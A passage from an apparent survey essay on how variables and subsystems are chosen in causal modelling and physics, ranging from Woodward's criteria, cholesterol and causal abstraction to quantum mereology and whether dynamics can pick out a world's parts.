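Franklin-Hall (2014), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, argues that Woodward's theory allows far too many variables, because anything that can take two values qualifies. Suppose a car crashes on a bend at 50 mph. One explanation uses a variable with the values "50 mph" and "20 mph", and another uses "over 30 mph" and "not over 30 mph". Woodward hoped to justify the second, higher-level explanation by requiring a cause to be "proportional" to its effect, meaning just enough to produce it.

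Franklin-Hall replies that both variables meet the requirement as he defines it. Also requiring a variable's values to cover every possibility would exclude the first, but she argues that this stronger rule favours explanations so general that they are almost empty, such as "something sufficient for a crash was present". She thinks balancing this rule against the stability of the causal relationship does not recover the explanations scientists actually give. She says the problem affects every theory of causal explanation, not only Woodward's.

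Woodward (2015), in *The Problem of Variable Choice*, assumes that some choices of variables are better than others for causal analysis and defends a set of criteria. Rice (2024), in *A Model-Based Approach to the Problem of Variable Choice*, lists seven. Good variables should

- be well-defined targets for interventions;
- have unambiguous effects on other variables when someone manipulates them;
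- be open to manipulation independently of one another;
- satisfy the causal Markov condition;
- allow relationships that are as close to deterministic as possible;
- have causal relationships that remain stable when background conditions change;
- produce a graph that accurately represents causal dependence.

These criteria exclude many poor choices. For example, *Phenomenological Causality* (Janzing and Garrido Mejia, 2022) describes a person's day by the hours spent on work, exercise, sleep and everything else. These hours must add up to 24, so nobody can change one without changing another, and the set fails the third criterion.

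The criteria don't always select a single set of variables. C and D fail the Markov condition, but the sum and difference of the particles' positions do as well as the positions themselves on all seven criteria. The final criterion doesn't distinguish them, because each graph accurately represents the dependence among its own variables. Woodward could accept this, since he claims only that some choices are better than others, but the criteria aren't enough for someone who wants causal structure to select one set of variables.

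### Total cholesterol

The standard example of an ambiguous intervention concerns cholesterol. Doctors once treated total cholesterol as a cause of heart disease, but experiments with different diets gave conflicting results. On the account that Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, give, total cholesterol is the sum of two components with opposite effects. Low-density lipoprotein (LDL) promotes heart disease and high-density lipoprotein (HDL) protects against it. (Later genetic studies cast doubt on whether HDL itself protects, but the logic of the example does not depend on this.)

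Some invented numbers show what goes wrong. Suppose a patient has an LDL level of 130 and an HDL level of 50, for a total of 180, and a 10% risk of heart disease. Each extra unit of LDL adds 0.1 percentage points to the risk, and each extra unit of HDL subtracts 0.2. Three diets all raise the total to 200:

| Diet | LDL | HDL | Total | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raises LDL only | 150 | 50 | 200 | 12% |
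| Raises HDL only | 130 | 70 | 200 | 6% |
| Raises both equally | 140 | 60 | 200 | 9% |

The question "What happens if total cholesterol rises to 200?" has no single answer, because the effect depends on which diet raises it. Randomly assigning patients to a diet doesn't solve this, because the result will be correct for that diet and misleading for the others.

Spirtes gives a version with bits, in which A and B are independent and C is their XOR. Flipping either A or B changes C. If C is the only variable in the model, the model does not distinguish between these two actions, even though they have different effects on anything that depends on A alone.

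Whether a variable is ambiguous also depends on the effect of interest. Dong (2022), in *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice*, points out that total cholesterol may be a good causal variable for some other health outcome. If an illness depended only on the sum of LDL and HDL, all three diets would have the same effect on it. Applying Woodward's second criterion to a variable therefore requires first specifying the other variables of interest.

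### When two causal models agree

Rubenstein and colleagues turn the lesson into a general test for whether a detailed model and a coarser one are consistent. The test needs a function τ that maps detailed states to coarse states, a list of allowed interventions on the detailed model, and a function ω that maps each of these to an intervention on the coarse model. The coarse model is an exact transformation of the detailed one if, for every allowed intervention i,

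P(τ(X) | do(i)) = P(Y | do(ω(i)))

Here X is the detailed state and Y is the coarse one. To predict how heating affects a gas, one could calculate the motion of every molecule and then compute the temperature and pressure, or use a model whose only variables are temperature and pressure. If the transformation between the models is exact, both methods give the same answer. Every coarse intervention must also correspond to at least one detailed intervention, and if one detailed intervention extends another, their coarse counterparts must be related in the same way.

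One of their theorems shows when averages pass this test. Suppose variables W₁, W₂, … affect variables Z₁, Z₂, … through linear equations. The average of the W's can be treated as a cause of the average of the Z's if every W has the same total effect on the Z's. For example, raising W₁ by one unit might raise Z₁ by 1 and Z₂ by 2, while raising W₂ by one unit raises Z₂ by 3. Each adds 3 to the sum of the Z's, so a given change in the average of the W's has the same effect on the average of the Z's whichever W changed. LDL and HDL fail this condition because their effects per unit are +0.1 and −0.2.

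The theorem allows only interventions that set all the W's together, all the Z's together, or both, and Rubenstein and colleagues warn that allowing more would make their transformations inexact. Conversely, restricting the interventions can make a bad variable usable. Total cholesterol would have an unambiguous effect on heart disease if every available diet kept LDL at three times HDL. A total of 180 would then always mean an LDL of 135 and an HDL of 45, with a risk of 11.5%, and a total of 200 would always mean 150 and 50, with a risk of 12%.

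The test also accepts many models. Rubenstein and colleagues offer no criterion for choosing among the exact transformations of a model, and they deny that there is a "correct" one. To stop the regress, the forum post *But Where do the Variables of my Causal Model come from?* proposes trusting a model if it is an exact transformation of one we already trust, starting from physics or computation. This works well for cholesterol, where chemistry supplies the detailed variables. But P₁ and P₂ are no more detailed than C and D, so a rule for moving upwards from the lowest level can't choose between them.

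Recent work on causal abstraction, the general study of such relations between models, faces the same difficulty. One common definition, constructive abstraction, sorts the low-level variables into separate blocks and computes each high-level variable from its own block. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) sets out this definition and shows that recoding a model's state, and translating its interventions to match, gives an exact transformation. The block rule would prevent someone who starts with the positions from building C and D, because each combines both particles, and would also prevent someone who starts with C and D from building the positions. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) derives many existing definitions of abstraction as special cases of a single one, each for a particular choice of causal queries, so the choice of definition partly reflects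 which queries must give the same results in both models.

Researchers test whether an artificial neural network implements a given algorithm by looking for the algorithm's variables in the network's internal activity. They run the network on two inputs, copy the supposed variable's value from one run into the other, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. *Parasite Features* (2026) distinguishes definitions of implementation that require the variable to be found in a set of actual neurons from those that first allow an "alignment map" to recode the network's activity.

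Such recoding can make the test far too easy. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that if alignment maps can be arbitrarily complex, any network can be matched perfectly to any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions, such as that the network's internal activity differs for every input. In experiments with non-linear maps, networks with random weights passed the copying test more than 80% of the time. These networks had not learned the task, so the map must have supplied much of the structure that the test appeared to find. The proof does not work if only linear maps are allowed, but restricting the maps in this way means assuming that the network's neurons are the right starting coordinates.

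### Variables built from causes and effects

Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2016), in *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems*, avoid starting with a list of candidate variables. They begin with two systems, an input I and an output J, each with a huge number of possible states. Two input states belong to the same class if setting the input to either gives the same probability for every output state:

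P(j | man(i₁)) = P(j | man(i₂)) for every j

Here "man" means that an experimenter sets the whole input state. Similarly, two output states belong to the same class if they are equally probable under every setting of the input. The resulting classes are the values of two macrovariables, a cause and an effect. These macrovariables form the coarsest description that keeps all the information about how the input affects the output.

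Chalupka and colleagues tested the method on a simulated experiment with 100 neurons and 10,000 images. A horizontal bar in an image made 50 of the neurons fire in a joint pulse with probability 0.8, and a vertical bar made the same 50 fire in a 30 Hz rhythm with probability 0.8. The other 50 did not respond to the images, but half the time they fired in a conspicuous rhythm of their own. From the raw images and recordings, the algorithm recovered a cause with four values (horizontal bar, vertical bar, both or neither) and an effect with four values (pulse, rhythm, both or neither). It left out the irrelevant rhythm, which ordinary clustering of the recordings would have picked up.

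The method has also recovered a concept that scientists already used. Chalupka, Bischoff and colleagues (2016), in *Unsupervised Discovery of El Nino*, applied it to winds and sea-surface temperatures in the equatorial Pacific. The method identified El Niño and La Niña, the unusually warm and cold states of that ocean, without any information about when they had occurred. Clustering the temperatures alone did not find El Niño, and neither did clustering wind and temperature together. Recovering an existing scientific category without being given it is encouraging for the natural abstraction hypothesis.

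This approach solves two of the earlier problems. Its classes do not depend on how the input or output is encoded, because they are defined on whole states. Reversibly scrambling the pixels, for example, would leave the same images grouped together. The approach also removes the ambiguity of interventions, because all the states in a class have the same effect on the output. With the invented cholesterol figures, it would replace total cholesterol with LDL − 2·HDL, which determines the risk of heart disease exactly.

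Chalupka and colleagues replace the choice of a full list of variables with the smaller choice of a cause system and an effect system, but someone must still make that choice. In the neuron experiment, if the output recorded only the rhythm of the responsive neurons, the images would fall into two classes instead of four, according to whether they contained a vertical bar. If it recorded only the unresponsive neurons, every image would be in the same class. If it included everything the input affects, hardly any two input states would have exactly the same effects, and the summary would be almost as detailed as the input.

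### Available measurements and available actions

Rice doubts that scientists usually have strong reasons to call their variables natural. He thinks the main justification for choosing particular variables is that scientists can build a workable model with them using the available measurements, data, theories and mathematical techniques. He calls this the "tyranny of availability". We can typically say only that a model's variables are the most natural of those scientists could have used, not the most natural overall.

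Rice criticizes, among others, the philosopher Robert Batterman, who argues that certain quantities in physics, intermediate in scale between atoms and everyday objects, are natural. His argument relies on the fluctuation-dissipation theorem, a result about systems with many particles. Rice accepts that there may be such reasons for considering variables natural in physics, but observes that biologists use the same averaging techniques where there is little hope of showing that the resulting variables are natural.

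If Rice is right, agreement among scientists is weaker evidence for natural abstractions than it looks, because scientists not only study the same world but also use the same instruments and mathematics. His argument does not show that scientists with other tools would end up with different variables, since instruments are physical systems too, and some quantities, such as temperature, may be easy to measure in many different ways.

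The actions available to an observer can affect even the direction of causation. Janzing and Garrido Mejia consider four variables with the equations

Y₁ = X₁ and X₂ = Y₂

so that X₁ causes Y₁, and Y₂ causes X₂. They then ask about the averages X̄ = (X₁ + X₂)/2 and Ȳ = (Y₁ + Y₂)/2. To make this concrete, suppose that X stands for wages and Y for prices in two regions of a country. In region 1 wages drive prices, and in region 2 prices drive wages. All four indices start at 100.

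| Action | Average wage | Average price |
|---|---|---|
| Raise wages in region 1 by 2 | 101 | 101 |
| Raise prices in region 1 by 2 | 100 | 101 |
| Raise wages in region 2 by 2 | 101 | 100 |
| Raise prices in region 2 by 2 | 101 | 101 |

If a government can act only in region 1, changing the national average wage changes the average price, but not the reverse. If it can act only in region 2, the opposite is true. Janzing and Garrido Mejia conclude that the causal direction between the averages depends on which actions are available as well as on the system.

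A defender of natural abstractions could dismiss the averages as bad variables, like total cholesterol, but whether they meet Woodward's second criterion depends on the available actions. They fail it for someone who can act in both regions, because raising the average wage has different effects depending on where wages rise, but they meet it for a government that can act in only one region.

Janzing and Garrido Mejia turn this dependence into a definition, which they call phenomenological causality. Given a set of elementary actions, X causes Y if every action either changes X while preserving the relation between X and Y, or changes that relation while leaving X alone. In one example, a player can swap red and blue balls in an urn one at a time, and can also add or remove red balls. Swaps change the number of blue balls but preserve its relation to the number of red balls, because the total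 stays the same. Adding or removing red balls changes the total but not the number of blue balls, so the number of blue balls causes the number of red balls. If the player could add and remove blue balls instead of red ones, the causal direction would reverse.

### Who decides what counts as an intervention?

Under the usual definition, an intervention on X affects other variables only through X. Checking this requires knowing what X affects, which the intervention was supposed to reveal. Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025), in *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, illustrate this circularity with a dialogue between two researchers, Omar and Sofia. Omar has measured two correlated quantities, A and B, and wants to know which causes the other. Sofia believes that A causes B, and predicts that setting B to 5 will leave A's distribution unchanged, with a mean of 0. If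 B causes A instead, the mean of A should move to 2.5.

Omar tries an action that makes B equal to 5 but also makes A equal to 1. Sofia replies that he must have intervened on A as well. When he finds an action that sets B to 5 and leaves A's distribution unchanged, she accepts it as the right intervention and declares her model confirmed. But she would have rejected any action that contradicted her prediction, so the experiment could not have proved her wrong.

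Jørgensen and colleagues prove that any rule for interpreting actions as interventions is circular if it satisfies all of four attractive requirements. Under such a rule, every causal model that fits the passive observations also passes every experimental test. They describe several rules that avoid this circularity, and suggest that experimental protocols and background knowledge often prevent it in practice. An experiment can then refute a causal model, but only given assumptions about which actions count as which interventions.

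Sometimes the physical set-up makes these assumptions hard to dispute. In another example from Janzing and Garrido Mejia, a child releases a ball from some point on a sloping track, and two light barriers measure its speed at the bottom. An older child may start the ball higher up, which changes the distribution of starting points but not how speed depends on them. Moving the light barriers changes how the measured speed depends on the starting point, but not the distribution of starting points. Changing the distribution of speeds while preserving the probability of each starting point given the speed would require changing both where the child releases the ball and where the barriers stand, and tuning the two changes to each other. We can reasonably say that the starting point causes the speed, because the child and the barriers are separate parts of the set-up.

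Economic variables rarely have such obvious parts. Janzing and Garrido Mejia ask which policies that influence a country's gross national product should count as interventions on it. Examining how the economy works internally would not answer that question.

"Available actions" can therefore mean the actions an agent can perform or the ones that count as elementary. What an agent can do to a system is a physical fact about the two of them, as it was for Robertson and Prunkl's experimenters with different membranes. It depends, for example, on whether a lever connects the two particles or whether a government controls wages in region 2. Which of an agent's possible actions are elementary is less clear, because pressing the lever is one movement of the hand but moves two particles. Janzing and Garrido Mejia suggest basing the distinction on the complexity of actions, but any measure of complexity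 also needs some account of which steps are simple.

On the first reading, the answer still depends on the observer, but through their body and tools rather than their free choice. This weakens the charge that the answer is arbitrary, though not completely, because agents can build new tools. A person who installs a lever, for example, changes which variables are easy to control.

It also supports critics of convergence by showing how two agents in one environment can arrive at different high-level causal models. The two regional governments would disagree about whether wages drive prices nationally, though neither would be wrong about the results of its own actions. But if they shared their findings, they could agree on the model with four variables and work out why their conclusions about the averages differed. Agents that act mainly by pushing on nearby objects also share many elementary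 actions, so they have much less room to disagree about rocks and gears than about economies.

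## Do the laws of motion decide what the parts of a system are?

One list of variables might make the laws of motion simpler than any other list. If so, the laws could determine the parts of a system, and nobody would have to choose them. An obvious rule is to pick the parts that interact least, but this rule gives a surprising answer for two equal masses joined by a spring.

Let x₁ and x₂ be the displacements of the masses from their resting places, and v₁ and v₂ their velocities. The energy is

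E = ½m·v₁² + ½m·v₂² + ½k(x₁ − x₂)²

The last term makes the masses interact, because expanding it gives a term −k·x₁x₂ that contains both positions. In terms of the sum S = x₁ + x₂ and the difference D = x₁ − x₂, with velocities V_S and V_D, the same energy is

E = ¼m·V_S² + ¼m·V_D² + ½k·D²

No term contains both S and D, so neither affects the other. The sum drifts at a constant speed, and the difference oscillates. The rule of least interaction therefore selects S and D, although each combines masses in two different places. The same happens with any force that depends only on separation. For a star and its planet, the rule selects their centre of mass and their separation. Wentworth defends natural latents by dividing the world up by place, whereas this rule selects variables that span different places.

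The new description also leaves out how its variables relate to the original parts. Carral, Garay and Vidotto (2023), in *On the tensorial structure of general covariant quantum systems*, consider two weakly coupled oscillators, such as two masses that are each attached to a wall by a spring and to each other by a weaker spring. If someone pulls one mass aside and lets go, its energy gradually passes to the other mass and back again. The non-interacting variables, called normal modes, each keep their energy. If the masses are equal, the wall springs are identical and the modes have frequencies of 1 and 1.1 cycles per second, the energy takes five seconds to cross from one mass to the other. One can work out this exchange from the modes only by knowing how they relate to the masses, and Carral and colleagues point out that the energy function alone does not supply this relation.

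### Dividing a quantum system

Most work on this problem concerns quantum systems and is called quantum mereology, after the study of parts and wholes. The simplest quantum system is a qubit, which has two perfectly distinguishable states, 0 and 1. A qubit can also be in a superposition, which assigns each of these states a complex number called an amplitude. The squared size of a state's amplitude is the probability of finding the qubit in that state when it is measured.

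Two qubits have four amplitudes, a₀₀, a₀₁, a₁₀ and a₁₁. If a₀₀a₁₁ = a₀₁a₁₀, each qubit has a definite state of its own. Otherwise the qubits are entangled, and only the pair has a definite state.

Suppose instead that a system has four amplitudes and no labels. Its possible states form a four-dimensional space, called a Hilbert space. To treat the system as two qubits, we have to choose four perpendicular axes in this space and label them 00, 01, 10 and 11. This choice divides the state space into subsystems, and the division is called a tensor product structure. (Changing the axes within one qubit does not change the division.) Garrabrant counted three divisions of four classical states, but this quantum system has infinitely many, because we can rotate the axes by any angle.

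Zanardi, Lidar and Lloyd, in *Quantum tensor product structures are observable-induced*, illustrate this with the Bell states, four states of two qubits that are as entangled as possible:

(00 + 11)/√2, (00 − 11)/√2, (01 + 10)/√2 and (01 − 10)/√2

We can identify each of these states by whether its qubits match and whether its sign is plus or minus. We can treat these two properties as new qubits, the first of which is the XOR again. None of the Bell states is entangled in this new division. However, (00 + 10)/√2, which is unentangled in the original division, is maximally entangled in the new one.

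Zanardi and colleagues argue that the measurements and interactions available to an experimenter determine which division is correct. The experimenter must be able to carry out the operations assigned to the parts, operations on different parts must give the same result in either order, and all the operations together must generate every possible operation on the system. They prove that any collection of operations satisfying these conditions determines a division. In some designs for quantum computers, for example, engineers find it easier to control the interaction between two electrons than to control either electron alone, which can favour the Bell-state division. Switching on different interactions during an experiment can change the parts.

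This makes the parts depend on the experimenter's equipment, much as Robertson and Prunkl made entropy depend on the available membranes. Researchers in a different programme try to identify the parts from the system's dynamics alone.

### Four energy levels

The Hamiltonian determines how a quantum state changes with time. It consists of a list of energy levels, each with its own axis in the state space. If the axes are unlabeled, Hamiltonians differ only in their lists of levels, so any division of the system into parts that follows from the Hamiltonian alone must follow from this list.

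Suppose a system has the levels 0, 1, 3 and 4. The table shows two ways to assign them to the states of two qubits.

| Assignment | E₀₀ | E₀₁ | E₁₀ | E₁₁ | Interaction coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In order | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Last two levels swapped | 0 | 1 | 4 | 3 | −0.5 |

In the first assignment, changing the first qubit from 0 to 1 always costs 3 units of energy, and changing the second always costs 1. Neither cost depends on the other qubit, so the qubits do not interact. In the second assignment, changing the second qubit to 1 costs one unit if the first qubit is 0, but releases one unit if the first qubit is 1. The coefficient in the last column measures this dependence:

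(E₀₀ − E₀₁ − E₁₀ + E₁₁)/4

The system and its energy levels are the same in both rows. Only the division into qubits differs, and that determines whether the qubits interact.

*Quantum mereology and subsystems from the spectrum* (Loizeau and Sels, 2024) shows that, in general, a system divides into two parts that do not interact exactly when its energy levels are all the sums of a number from one list and a number from another. The levels 0, 1, 3 and 4, for example, are the sums from the lists {0, 3} and {0, 1}. No such lists exist for the levels 0, 1, 3 and 5, and the smallest interaction coefficient that any arrangement of them gives is 0.25.

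The rule of least interaction again leaves out some ways of dividing the system. *Realism and Ontology in Quantum Mechanics and String Theory* (Dawid and Franzmann, 2025) describes a four-level Hamiltonian that can be read as either of two pairs of interacting qubits. With suitable numbers, its levels are −5, −3, 3 and 5. In one reading, the qubits interact with strength 3 and a magnetic field of strength 2 acts on both. In the other, they interact with strength 2 and magnetic fields act only on the first qubit. But these levels are also the sums of ±4 and ±1, so the system can also be divided into a third pair of qubits that do not interact. The rule would select this pair, just as it selected the sum and difference of the masses' positions.

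### Can locality be recovered from the energy levels?

Cotler, Penington and Ranard (2017), in *Locality from the Spectrum*, instead allow interactions of any strength, but only among small groups of parts. A Hamiltonian is 2-local, for instance, if every interaction involves at most two parts. One can also require the parts to form a chain or a lattice in which only neighbours interact.

Few Hamiltonians can meet such a requirement. Ten qubits have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 energy levels, which could take any values. A 2-local Hamiltonian has only 436 adjustable numbers: one for the overall energy, three for each qubit and nine for each of the 45 pairs. These are too few to produce every list of 1,024 levels, so for almost every list, no division into ten qubits makes the Hamiltonian 2-local.

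Cotler and colleagues argue that a system with a local division usually has only one. Finding a second local division for a given Hamiltonian is equivalent to keeping the division fixed and finding a second local Hamiltonian with the same energy levels. (Reordering the parts or changing the axes within a part does not count as a difference.) They prove that if a class of local Hamiltonians on a system of fixed size contains one suitable example with a unique local division, then almost every Hamiltonian in the class also has a unique local division.

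The theorem does not provide the example, so they searched for one by computer. They generated 1,000 random Hamiltonians for chains of six qubits with identical interactions between neighbours. For each, they started from another random Hamiltonian and adjusted it until its energy levels matched those of the original. Every search ended at the original Hamiltonian or a trivially different version of it. This is good evidence, though not a proof, that these chains have unique local divisions within their class. For ten qubits with arbitrary pair interactions, the calculation showed only that the number of local divisions is almost always finite.

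One important exception is the Ising model, a row of magnetic atoms in which neighbours interact and a sideways magnetic field acts on each atom. As before, we can record either which way each atom points or whether it agrees with the next. In the second description, the interaction between neighbouring atoms becomes a field that acts on single variables. The sideways field flips atoms, which changes each atom's agreement with both neighbours, so it becomes an interaction between neighbouring variables. Apart from the ends of the row, the two descriptions have the same form, and both are local. But flipping one of the new variables means flipping a whole stretch of atoms. Physicists call such pairs of descriptions dual, and Cotler and colleagues found many more duals of the Ising model by computer.

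A theorem about almost all Hamiltonians may not hold for a particular one. The Hamiltonians that physicists use tend to be simple and symmetrical, so they are far from a random sample. The theorem also covers only systems with finitely many levels. Cotler and colleagues expect similar results for very large systems, but warn that infinite ones can behave differently.

Approximate locality is easier to find. They suspected that most Hamiltonians would lack even an approximately local division. However, Loizeau and Sels report that 2-local Hamiltonians can reproduce the energy levels of large random matrices, a standard model of chaotic quantum systems, with an error that shrinks exponentially as the system grows. When they divided such systems into two halves, the remaining mismatch in the levels also shrank exponentially. Whether the best division into halves is unique is an open question.

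Identifying a system's parts from its energy levels is also harder when the system is large. As a system with local interactions grows, the distribution of its energy levels approaches a bell curve. Adding two independent quantities that each follow a bell curve gives another bell curve, so a system whose levels followed one exactly could be divided into non-interacting parts in endlessly many ways. Loizeau and Sels conclude that any information about the parts must lie in the small departures from the curve. One measure of these departures is the average fourth power of the energy's distance from the mean, in standard deviations. It is 3 for a bell curve and roughly 3 − 2/M for M independent terms of similar size, so ten identical qubits that do not interact give 2.8. In principle, someone could estimate how many parts a sealed box contains by heating it and measuring how much energy it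 absorbs at each temperature, but this would not show what the parts are or how many states each one has.

### Looking for classical behaviour

Everyday objects have definite positions and follow predictable paths. In *Quantum Mereology*, Carroll and Singh (2020) look for a way to divide the whole into a system and its environment that produces such behaviour. They want robustness, meaning that certain states of the system stay largely unentangled with the environment. They also want predictability, meaning that a system with a nearly definite position stays localised as it moves along an approximately classical path.

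Their algorithm tries different ways of dividing the system into parts. For each, it starts from states with a definite position and no entanglement, and calculates how quickly the entanglement grows and the position spreads. It expresses both as entropies and selects the division for which the larger of the two is smallest.

Most Hamiltonians have no division that does well on this test. Under a typical Hamiltonian and division, the system quickly becomes about as entangled with its environment as it can be. Carroll and Singh contrast this with Schrödinger's cat, which ends up in two branches, alive and dead, instead of an astronomical number. Even when a Hamiltonian has a division that does well, the criterion of classical behaviour need not select only one. Adil, Rudolph and colleagues (2024), in *A Search for Classical Subsystems in Quantum Worlds*, fix a Hamiltonian and look for divisions,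 potentially several, that have approximately classical subsystems.

A related proposal is to divide a system into the parts that retain their information longest. This is the division with the least scrambling, which is the spread of information from one part into the others. Zanardi, Dallas and Andreadakis (2025), in *Mereological Quantum Phase Transitions*, ask how much this division changes when the Hamiltonian changes slightly.

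The coupled masses give a rough idea of the answer. Suppose the masses are equal, the coupling is weak, and one mass would oscillate about 10% faster than the other if they were separate. With a suitable coupling strength, each normal mode is 99.8% the motion of one mass, so the parts that interact least are practically the masses themselves. Lowering the faster mass's frequency to match the slower one's makes each mode an equal mixture of the two motions. The weaker the coupling, the smaller the adjustment needed to change the parts completely.

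Zanardi and colleagues show that the same thing can happen in systems of many qubits, where the sensitivity can grow without limit as the system gets larger. They call this a mereological phase transition, by analogy with the freezing of water. In simulations of an Ising chain with a second magnetic field, the sensitivity peaked sharply where the second field vanished and the model became exactly solvable. The amount of scrambling need not jump at such a point, even though the parts do. Two agents who applied this rule with slightly different estimates of a field could therefore make nearly the same predictions but divide the system into very different parts.

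### The dispute over unique emergence

An energy level determines an axis in the state space, but not which way the axis points. This ambiguity affects entanglement even in the simplest example. If the levels 0, 1, 3 and 4 are assigned to 00, 01, 10 and 11 as before, and the system's state has an amplitude of ½ for each, the qubits are unentangled because a₀₀a₁₁ and a₀₁a₁₀ are both ¼. Reversing the axis labelled 11 leaves the energies of the four labelled states unchanged, and the new qubits still don't interact, but a₁₁ becomes −½. The two products are then −¼ and ¼, so the new qubits are as entangled as possible.

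The two divisions have different natural latents. Measurements on the original qubits share no information, so the only natural latent is a constant. Suitable measurements on the new qubits always give the same result, and that result is a one-bit natural latent. Yet the Hamiltonian has the same form in both divisions, and Cotler and colleagues count such divisions as equivalent. Even where their theorem applies, it determines the form of the interactions but not what information the parts share.

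Stoica's *3D-Space and the preferred basis cannot uniquely emerge from the quantum structure* (2021) turns this kind of ambiguity into a general argument against Hilbert-space fundamentalism. This is the thesis that a Hamiltonian and a state vector (the list of amplitudes without any labels) determine everything else about the world, including space and particles. Carroll and Singh have defended a version of it.

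Suppose a rule takes the Hamiltonian and the state and returns a division into parts. Stoica considers a transformation that leaves the Hamiltonian unchanged but turns the state into a physically different one, as reversing the axis can do. Applying the rule to the new state, then undoing the transformation on both the state and the division, gives back the original Hamiltonian and state with a division that meets all the rule's conditions. If the rule gave this same division for the original state, the parts are related to the two states in exactly the same way, so the division cannot reflect the physical difference between them. If the rule gave a different division, its answer is not unique. Stoica concludes that no structure that emerges from the Hamiltonian and the state alone can be both unique and physically relevant.

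The passage of time is one such transformation, because it changes the state but not the Hamiltonian. For certain Hamiltonians it may be practically the only one. If the energy levels of a finite system have no simple numerical relations, waiting long enough brings the system arbitrarily close to the result of any transformation that leaves the Hamiltonian unchanged. The rule would then leave only the time undetermined. Stoica notes that one could read this as spacetime emerging uniquely, even though space does not.

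Soulas, Franzmann and Di Biagio (2025) reply to this argument in *On the emergence of preferred structures in quantum theory* and examine its apparent conflict with the theorem of Cotler and colleagues. Summarizing the reply, Dawid and Franzmann say that the Hamiltonian alone cannot fix a unique division, but that the Hamiltonian and the state together may be enough to select one "in a relational and physically meaningful sense". Soulas and colleagues construct such a division, the one in which the state has specified patterns of entanglement, and offer it as a counterexample to Stoica.

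Stoica (2026), in *Comment on "On the emergence of preferred structures in quantum theory"*, answers that entanglement changes with time. The swapped levels 0, 1, 4 and 3 illustrate the problem. Suppose the system again starts with an amplitude of ½ for each state, and the rule is to choose the division that gives the levels in this order and leaves the state unentangled. This rule selects a single division. If we keep that division, the interaction maximally entangles the qubits at time π/2 (in units where the reduced Planck constant is 1) and disentangles them again by time π. But if we reapply the rule at each moment, it selects a new division each time, and the qubits are never entangled.

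Stoica argues that this leaves three options:

- The specified entanglement changes with time, and someone has to supply the schedule.
- Someone applies the rule at one special moment and keeps the resulting division from then on.
- The entanglement between the parts never changes, which contradicts experiments.

He thinks the first two amount to putting the division in by hand. He compares them to setting the electron's mass to its measured value and then claiming that it emerged from the theory.

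The second option may be less arbitrary than this comparison suggests. The universe started in a state of low entropy, and Carroll and Singh already assume that systems begin unentangled with their environment, so one could try to define the parts by requiring little entanglement at the beginning. But that definition depends on when the beginning was, which the Hamiltonian and the current state vector don't specify. Stoica's argument seems right about a rule that uses only those two. He also allows that one might derive some features of the physical laws from the energy levels without trying to derive a full description of the world.

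### Deriving causal order

A Hamiltonian describes change over time, so any attempt to derive a system's parts from it assumes the order of events. In *Causality from the spectrum*, Kushwaha, Loizeau and colleagues (2026) try to derive that order as well.

Two agents, Alice and Bob, work in separate laboratories. Each receives a quantum system, acts on it and sends it out again. A process matrix gives the probability of every combination of results, without assuming that either agent acts first. Some process matrices fit no definite order. In one game, each agent receives a random bit and must guess the other's. If one of them acts first, that agent knows nothing about the other's bit, so they cannot both be right more than half the time. Some processes without a definite order would allow them to both guess correctly up to about 57% of the time.

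Like a Hamiltonian, a process matrix has a spectrum, a list of characteristic numbers that does not depend on how anyone divides the system. One well-known process without a definite order has a spectrum of eight zeros and eight halves, and so does an ordinary process in which Alice acts before Bob. A change of axes therefore turns one into the other. Kushwaha and colleagues find that some other processes have no definite order under any division. Their main result is that, as systems become very large, randomly chosen processes have a division that brings them close to a definite order or to a random mixture of definite orders.

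The original Alice and Bob still have no definite causal order. Kushwaha and colleagues stress that the change of axes redefines the agents, so the new Alice's input may be a mixture of the old Alice's output and the old Bob's input. The result is also a problem for Wentworth's expectation that the world's causal structure will favour one way of dividing it into variables. Here a process has a definite causal structure only after someone has divided it suitably, and we prefer that division because it makes the structure definite.

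### What a selection criterion assumes

Every criterion has to be applied to a list of candidate divisions. Carroll and Singh fix the sizes of the system and the environment in advance. Loizeau and Sels look for two equal halves made of qubits. For Zanardi, Dallas and Andreadakis, the candidates correspond to the different operations that an observer might be able to perform, so the list again depends on the experimenter's equipment.

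The candidates also assume a view of what a part is. Tensor product structures don't directly describe electrons, or the fields in theories of fundamental forces. *Partitions in quantum theory* (Vanrietvelde, Mestoudjian and Arrighi, 2025) broadens the definition of a partition to cover such cases. In some of these partitions, the whole contains information that one can't get by measuring the parts separately and comparing all the results, so a summary built from what the parts share would miss it.

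The criteria that use a Hamiltonian cannot be applied to a theory without one. Quantum theories of gravity often have no preferred time variable, and replace the Hamiltonian with a constraint that every physical state must satisfy. In Carral and colleagues' example, the constraint is zero for all physical states, so it gives no basis for preferring one division of them over another.

The Hamiltonian also does not supply a reason to prefer a local or classical division. Carroll and Singh say they are looking for the most useful division, and they interpret "useful" as allowing an approximately classical description. This is a sensible aim for creatures that make predictions and keep records.

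Cotler and colleagues suggest a physical reason to prefer locality. In a randomly chosen division, nearly everything interacts with everything else, so an observer who started out compact would soon spread across the whole system. Only a division with local interactions can contain observers who stay in one place for long. They add that locality may not be enough, because strong and chaotic interactions could entangle a compact observer with its surroundings just as quickly. Dawid and Franzmann similarly hold that the universe's dynamics and our place in it, rather than convenience, determine which objects we should take to exist.

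This reason supports convergence if the world has only one local division, because all lasting observers would then be compact in the same sense and would tend to find the same parts. In a world with dual descriptions, like those of the Ising model, an observer who was compact in one description might be spread out in the other. Each description could in principle have its own compact observers, and the two groups would disagree about what the world's parts were, even though the same Hamiltonian governed both.

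## Can the dynamics pick out macrovariables without a list of parts?

A natural latent captures what the parts of a system share, so finding one requires dividing the system into parts first. Some physicists and probability theorists instead look for a summary whose future can be predicted as well from its present value as from the full microstate. This condition concerns the whole state and how it changes, so it needs no list of parts.

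### Summaries that forecast themselves

The simplest setting is a Markov chain, a system in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state. One example is the Ehrenfest urn, a toy model of a gas spreading between two chambers. One hundred numbered balls sit in two urns, and at each step a randomly chosen ball moves to the other urn. The microstate lists which urn each ball is in.

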